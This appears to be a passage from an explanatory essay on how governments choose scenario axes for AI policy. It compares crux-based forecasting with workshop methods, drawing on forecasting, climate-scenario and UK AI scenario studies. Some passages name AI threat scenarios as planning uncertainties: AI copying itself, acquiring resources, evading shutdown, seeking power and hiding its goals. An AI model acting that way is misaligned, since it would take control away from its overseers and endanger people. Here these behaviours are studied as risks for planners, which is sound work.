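| 3 | A lot | No | Cooperative |
| 4 | A lot | Yes | Hostile |

For any two axes, each of the four combinations of poles appears once. The set therefore varies as much on each pair of axes as a two-by-two matrix would, with no extra stories.

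Carlsen's *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* develops a mathematical version of this idea to avoid two common faults in scenario sets. Some sets contain only scenarios close to business as usual, and others mix cautious scenarios with a few arbitrarily chosen extreme ones. Carlsen also tested existing climate storylines and found them less diverse than they could have been.

A set of scenarios chosen only for diversity can leave out the future that matters most. The four scenarios above don't include one in which a hostile government controls capable, obedient AI and orders it to attack other countries' hospitals. If the ministry's plan would fail in that scenario, the set should include it. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) uses optimisation to select scenarios that differ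 from one another and expose weaknesses in a policy. *Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) uses optimisation to find sets that are diverse, plausible and comprehensive.

The ministry could do something similar by hand. It might replace scenario 2, in which AI seeks power but can do little alone, with the missing attack scenario. This would make the set less balanced but probably more useful.

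Carlsen and Talebian found that the scenario sets they assessed were fairly diverse, but they asked whether covering more futures also adds redundant scenarios. A planner can check axes for redundancy too. A new axis should change the ministry's best choice in at least one scenario, and its value should add information beyond what the other axes provide.

Two axes are the easiest to explain, and they are enough if a third would be too hard to explain. With three axes, four stories can cover every combination of poles from any two axes. Four axes need five stories, and five axes need six, which is more than most ministers will read.

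## Crux-based and workshop-chosen axes compared

A group of officials could write down three plausible axes for AI in an afternoon, without 1,200 hours of debate or any conditional forecasts. No published study seems to have had one team derive axes from cruxes and another choose them in a workshop for the same decision. Researchers have made several narrower comparisons, each testing only one or two of the qualities a planner might want.

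### What "better" could mean

| Better axes would be | A possible test |
|---|---|
| More informative about the outcome | Experts forecast the outcome for each end of the axis, and planners measure how far the forecasts move |
| More relevant to the decision | Planners check whether the best option changes from one scenario to another |
| Wider in coverage | Outsiders list futures that worry them, and planners count those that no scenario resembles |
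| Easier to understand | Readers take a short quiz on the scenarios |
| More often used | Planners look for decisions that drew on the scenarios |
| Reproducible | A second team gets the same brief, and planners compare the two sets of axes |

These qualities can conflict. In the renewable energy example, analysts accepted a slightly less accurate description of the failures so it would fit into one sentence. Frequent use is weak evidence of quality, since a department can quote a memorable set of scenarios for years without changing any decision because of it.

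Planners can't look up how each method performs. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, report that there are at least 23 ways of creating scenarios and that researchers have tested few of them. They suggest that many scholars avoid experiments because laboratory tasks seem too simple to reveal anything about real organisations. Gall, Vallet and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Solutions for Uncertain Futures*, and Steinmann (2024) observe that finished scenarios have also received little evaluation. Goodspeed (2017), in *An Evaluation Framework for the Use of Scenarios in Urban Planning*, reviewed existing evaluations from planning, environmental work and management, and used them to propose a framework for judging urban scenarios.

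### Interview questions against popular ones

The best-known comparison comes from the conditional trees study, in which McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions from their interviews with ten from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. They chose the ten mainly because they had many users, and limited how many came from well-known authors, whose followers might have inflated the user counts. Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent, rated the questions. The table shows some of the average scores, as percentages of the maximum value of information.

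| Question | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interview | 6.34% |
| AI shuts people out of bank accounts, elections or similar | Interview | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning keeps doubling every two years | Interview | 1.68% |
| Researchers succeed at "superalignment" | Platform | 0.28% |
| A machine passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | Platform | 0.27% |
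| AI buys goods and services on its own | Interview | 0.02% |
| AI makes films | Platform | 0.00% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = .025, so a gap this large would be unlikely if the two kinds were equally informative). For 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

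The averages depend heavily on a few answers. Without the question about large-scale deaths, the interview questions for later dates would be less than five times as informative as the platform ones. For 2030, removing one outlying answer about bank accounts and elections would reduce the interview questions' advantage from ninefold to about sixfold, which is still large.

The two sets of questions were also selected differently. Most of the interview questions had passed a quick filter that favoured high scores, while the platform questions were chosen only for popularity. The filter may not have helped much, since it had at first eliminated the question that came top, and its scores for 2030 barely predicted the later scores. But the researchers also included two interview questions drawn at random from the filter's low scorers, and these averaged 0.14 per cent, about the same as the platform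 questions' 0.12. Two questions are too few to show how much of the advantage came from the interviews and how much from the filtering.

Different raters might have found a smaller gap. The concerned experts rated only two of the platform questions, but they ranked one of them, about machines matching human intelligence, third out of 13. That question scored 4.19 per cent among the concerned experts and 0.14 per cent among the superforecasters. The timing of the ratings also differed. Seven superforecasters rated eight of the ten platform questions and two of the interview questions in a later survey.

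Even a perfect version of this study would not have tested workshop axes. People on forecasting sites pick questions they enjoy or expect to predict well, and nobody had asked them which questions bear on extinction. McCaslin and colleagues say it is unsurprising that questions designed to be informative scored higher. Workshop participants discuss what matters for a particular subject, so their choices might be much better than a popularity ranking. A workshop would also be unlikely to choose AI-made films as an axis for extinction scenarios. Scoring its broader axes, such as "capability", would first require turning them into several precise questions.

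The study does provide some evidence about coverage. One member of the research team checked whether the platforms' AI questions covered 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment. The questions mostly or fully captured only two of the ideas and partly captured 12. The other 17 were mostly or entirely missing. This was one person's judgement, but it suggests that interviews can find subjects that a popular list lacks.

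The study gives less reason to expect that another team would get the same ranking. In the experts' results, no two questions differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons. A planner can therefore have some confidence that interviews produce more informative questions than a popularity ranking, but much less that the top two questions are the best two.

### Experiments with scenario users

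Parker and colleagues compared scenarios more directly. They studied scenario discovery through two experiments and a set of interviews with experts.

Scenarios that set limits on combinations of inputs, instead of on single inputs, can describe the failures more accurately and in fewer words. People in the experiments preferred these scenarios, but mainly when the combined inputs were similar in meaning. In the AI licensing sketch, readers could probably make sense of an axis that combined the licensed developers' lead with the time needed to prepare defences, since both are delays in months. An axis that combined the lead with the share of AI models from abroad would be much harder to follow. Similarly, an axis that merges several cruxes into "loss of control" only works if readers can see why its parts belong together.

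In the interviews, experts found the qualitative scenarios easier to understand and most useful for scoping (working out what the problem includes). They thought the scenarios found with a model contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing trade-offs and making choices.

This comes closest to a direct answer, and it supports using different methods at different stages of the work. But the interviews recorded experts' opinions of the scenarios, not the quality of the decisions people made with them. Crux-based axes also fall somewhere between the two types. They come with scores, as a model's results do, but the scores measure changes in people's forecasts, not where a policy fails.

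A later experiment by Gong, Lempert and colleagues, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), did measure decisions. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, balancing economic and environmental goals under considerable uncertainty. *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (Maven's Notebook, 2023) summarises a talk in which Andrew Parker, one of the researchers, explained the design. There were 79 possible combinations of policies. Eighteen had a relatively high expected value, and five of those also held up well across a wide range of futures.

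The researchers randomly assigned participants to a computer display built around either scenarios or forecasts. The groups were equally good at finding strategies with a high expected value, but those who saw scenarios chose the five robust strategies more often, largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases. Those who saw forecasts were more likely to say they tended to picture a single future and plan for it. Only the forecast display included probabilities, and these didn't seem to help.

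The experiment is a good argument for using scenarios, but it doesn't show how to choose their axes, because it compared scenarios with forecasts, not with other scenarios. Researchers could adapt the design to compare two ways of choosing axes. Two teams would receive the same decision, outcome and budget, and one would choose its axes from cruxes while the other chose them in a workshop. Officials would then receive one of the two sets of scenarios at random and choose from policies that the researchers had already tested in a model. Repeating this with several pairs of teams would also show whether either method gives similar axes each time.

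### Testing experts' choices in climate scenarios

Climate researchers have come closer to checking expert-chosen scenarios against a model. Many of them use five scenarios called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). The two axes are how hard it would be for society to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a changing climate. One pathway is low on both axes, one is high on both, two are high on one and low on the other, and SSP2 is in the middle.

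Experts were to write a story for each pathway based on the driving forces they judged most important, and modellers would then add numbers. Rozenberg, Guivarch and colleagues (2014), in *Building SSPs for climate policy analysis*, worried that experts could pick the wrong forces. For example, an urban world is more exposed to floods and heat waves and a rural one to drought and famine, so it is hard to guess which is more vulnerable overall.

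They therefore worked backwards. They took likely drivers from the existing literature and gave each two or three possible settings:

- population growth (three settings)
- how quickly poorer countries' productivity catches up (three)
- global financial imbalances (two)
- how much energy people's lifestyles and industries need (two)
- the supply of fossil fuels (two)
- the availability of low-carbon technology (two)
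- inequality within countries (two)

These give 288 combinations, of which 286 produced usable results. The researchers sorted the results by total carbon emissions, to represent the challenge of mitigation, and by the incomes of the poorest fifth of people in a group of developing countries, to represent the challenge of adaptation. An algorithm then searched for the drivers that best separated the pathways.

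Energy needs, inequality and the speed of catching up mattered most. Fossil fuel supply mattered for few pathways, if any, although it would be an obvious choice for a list of the forces behind climate change. In the model, scarce oil raises emissions by making people switch to coal, but it also lowers them by making energy more expensive, which encourages efficiency. These effects largely cancel out, but a workshop could easily miss that and rate fossil fuel supply as both important and uncertain.

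The ranking changed when the researchers measured the two challenges differently, using the cost of a climate policy and the share of jobs in agriculture. Low-carbon technology mattered for four pathways instead of one, and financial imbalances mattered for three. Only 44 of the 286 futures belonged to the same pathway under both sets of measures. Part of the first result also followed from the method, because the researchers had used inequality to calculate the incomes of the poor. They used a single model and describe their analysis as preliminary.

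The middle pathway, SSP2, was hard to describe in every version. In the main analysis, the best description the algorithm found covered only 45 per cent of the futures in that region, so very different combinations of drivers can lead to a middling result. AI planners should expect the same of a scenario with "moderate" risk, which could mean capable AI under good control or weak AI under poor control. They would have to choose one of these stories or write both.

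Rozenberg and colleagues tested the drivers behind the two axes but took the axes as given. The study therefore shows that some plausible drivers would have added little to the stories, but not whether experts had chosen the right axes.

### AI scenario sets beside the cruxes

Existing AI scenarios show how much the two approaches differ. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* used the five critical uncertainties chosen in 2023. The office consulted more than 70 experts for the scenarios and a related paper on risks, but had to work quickly to be ready for the UK's AI Safety Summit that November. The report warns that it may have missed some evidence or perspectives, and that the scenarios may not suit every question about AI policy.

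Its uncertainties included AI's capability, who owns and has access to the systems, and whether developers can make them safe. The Government Office for Science's definition of safety includes how well systems cope with new settings. A related UK government page also lists geopolitics and public attitudes among the factors behind the scenarios.

The next table compares two scenario sets from 2026 with the adversarial collaboration's leading cruxes for 2030. One is the Government Office for Science's update, published on 15 June. The other is the World Economic Forum's set on jobs, which draws on the views of companies' chief strategy officers and other experts.

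| Subject | Government Office for Science | World Economic Forum | Leading cruxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress | Capability | Pace of AI advancement | Whether AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown |
| Safety | Security | – | How hard alignment is; whether AI seeks power |
| International relations | Global cooperation | – | War between major powers, or a joint safety body |
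| Access to AI | Distribution and model access | – | – |
| Work and everyday use | Adoption; labour displacement | Workforce readiness | – |
| Weapons and pathogens | – | – | Whether a technology that could cause extinction exists |

AI progress appears in every column, and the Centre for Future Generations also made it an axis. But in the workshop sets it is a broad scale from slow to fast, while the cruxes are about specific abilities that would make AI hard to control. This difference matters to a government deciding what to monitor. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that officials worried about extinction who mainly track general capabilities and investment may be giving those signals too much weight.

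The cruxes also separate questions that a scenario can tie together. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, one of the 2026 scenarios describes AI systems that have hidden goals and control critical systems. In the same scenario, the United States and China are in an arms race and have made safety a low priority. A reader could conclude that ending the race would remove the danger. If AI power-seeking and relations between the major powers were separate axes, the reader would also see a world where countries cooperate but AI systems still develop hidden goals.

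The workshop sets include several important subjects that the cruxes lack, such as who can use advanced AI, how quickly firms adopt it, and what happens to people who lose their jobs. Most of this difference probably comes from the ultimate question, which was about existential catastrophe. If it had been about unemployment, adoption and training might well have ranked highest. The table therefore can't show that either method generally overlooks important subjects, and cruxes about extinction would be a poor replacement for a labour ministry's axes.

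The table also suggests that a second workshop might not choose all the same axes. Workshops seem to choose AI progress reliably, but the other axes depend a good deal on the brief and on who takes part. For example, a project about jobs, with chief strategy officers among its contributors, unsurprisingly chose workforce skills, which companies can influence through training.

The evidence for crux-based axes is no stronger. The conditional trees study and the adversarial collaboration both found that less worried people valued questions about concrete harms, while more worried people valued questions about advanced capabilities or alignment. But the same institute ran both projects, and the eight superforecasters who rated the conditional trees questions had also taken part in the collaboration, so an independent team might find something different.

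### What workshops do well

Workshops take much less time. Fifteen people who spend an hour choosing axes use 15 hours of working time, about an eightieth of what participants spent on the adversarial collaboration. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, recommends the two-by-two matrix to its teams as structured and efficient. *Scenario Building*, by the French foresight organisation Futuribles, lists speed, flexibility and the diversity of the group among the method's strengths. A small department that has to report within a month may have no other realistic option.

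Workshop-chosen axes can also help with acceptance, because officials who helped to choose an axis have some reason to take the resulting scenarios seriously, while a list of scores from strangers is easy to ignore. None of the studies above measured this effect. Crux-based axes may be more acceptable to sceptics, who are less likely to dismiss an axis as alarmist if sceptics' forecasts helped to select it.

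Of the two kinds of scenario, only those chosen by expert judgement have a record of use in AI policy. The Government Office for Science says that people across government have used its first set of AI scenarios widely and regularly ask for it. However, the office produced those scenarios itself, and its account doesn't show that any department changed its plans. No government seems to have adopted a set derived from cruxes, so the two kinds can't yet be compared on use.

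Perhaps the best argument for workshops is that they let participants raise issues that no expert disputes. Ministry staff, for example, could have brought up the ministry's difficulty in hiring engineers. Workshops can also begin before anyone has settled on an outcome, which fits the finding by Parker and colleagues that qualitative scenarios are most useful for scoping.

However, only the people invited to a workshop benefit from taking part. A workshop of senior managers can choose an axis about workers' skills without hearing from any workers. Organisers who value a workshop for its participation should check who is missing, as they would for a panel of forecasters.

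### The case against the two-by-two workshop

Critics have complained about these workshops for years. Roth (2024) cites earlier work that calls the scenario process a "simplistic, off-the-shelf tool" and scenarios reductionist by design. Roth adds that some apparently more sophisticated methods still sort their factors on a two-by-two grid.

Planners also differ in how they interpret the method. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, found considerable variation even among planners from the same tradition, and they contrast two versions. Two teams could therefore do different things while believing they are following the same procedure, which makes it harder for one to reproduce the other's axes.

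Another complaint, made in the practitioners' guide *2x2 Uncertainty* on the website Libarynth, is that the technique tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present. Lempert adds that scenarios chosen by experts can be ambiguous and biased, and can make people think they have understood one another when they haven't. For example, two participants may both vote for an axis called "AI safety" when one is thinking of chatbots that give bad medical advice and the other of systems that resist shutdown.

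In his talk, Parker described "production blocking", in which a group that brainstorms together comes up with fewer ideas than its members would have produced alone. Someone discussing a colleague's idea isn't thinking of a new one. Overconfidence can also get worse in groups. Parker cautioned that researchers have hardly studied these effects in scenario work, so nobody knows how much they affect the choice of axes.

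Several of these criticisms apply equally to axes derived from cruxes. A matrix with two excellent axes still leaves out every other factor, and a vivid story about either axis can seem more likely than it is. In Parker's example, a hot, urbanised future may feel more probable than a hot future alone, even though it can't be. Cruxes mainly help with vague wording and weak links to the outcome. A planner who thinks the matrix is too simple should keep more variables, whichever method produced them.

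### Combining the two

Lempert reserves robust decision making and scenario discovery for cases where uncertainty is deep, the system is complex, and there are many ways to hedge. For a simpler problem, ordinary scenario planning may be enough. By this standard, a government designing a long-term licensing scheme for AI has good reason to use the more elaborate methods, but a department with only two options and a deadline next month probably doesn't.

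Most planners are somewhere in between and can use a workshop for some steps and scores for others. The plan below is only a suggestion that draws on the evidence above.

1. Fifteen participants write down uncertainties on their own, which avoids production blocking. They then meet for two hours to agree on the decision and the outcome, and combine their lists.
2. Staff turn the ten most promising uncertainties into precise questions.
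3. Twenty forecasters from opposing camps spend about 20 minutes on each question.
4. The participants meet for another two hours, look at the scores, check which answers would change the decision, and choose the axes.

Excluding staff time and participants' preparation, this takes about 127 hours, roughly a tenth of the time participants spent on the adversarial collaboration. The officials who have to act on the scenarios still make the final choice, but they can see which of the uncertainties they favour would change anyone's forecast.

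A team with a model can instead let people choose the axes and use the model to test the drivers behind them, as in the climate study. Rozenberg and colleagues also imagined a shared online database of results from many models, from which each user could select scenarios for a particular decision. A similar database for AI would suit departments that find a general set of scenarios too broad, but most of the models it would need don't exist yet.

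The two sources will sometimes disagree, and a low score shouldn't automatically eliminate an axis that the workshop wanted. If the axis affects whether a policy works but not how large the danger is, such as the ministry's shortage of engineers, it still belongs in the scenarios. If the forecasters had never considered the axis, planners should explain why the participants raised it and ask for new forecasts. If both camps understand the question and the answer would change neither their forecasts nor the ministry's choice, planners can drop the axis, which the participants probably chose because people talk about it a lot.
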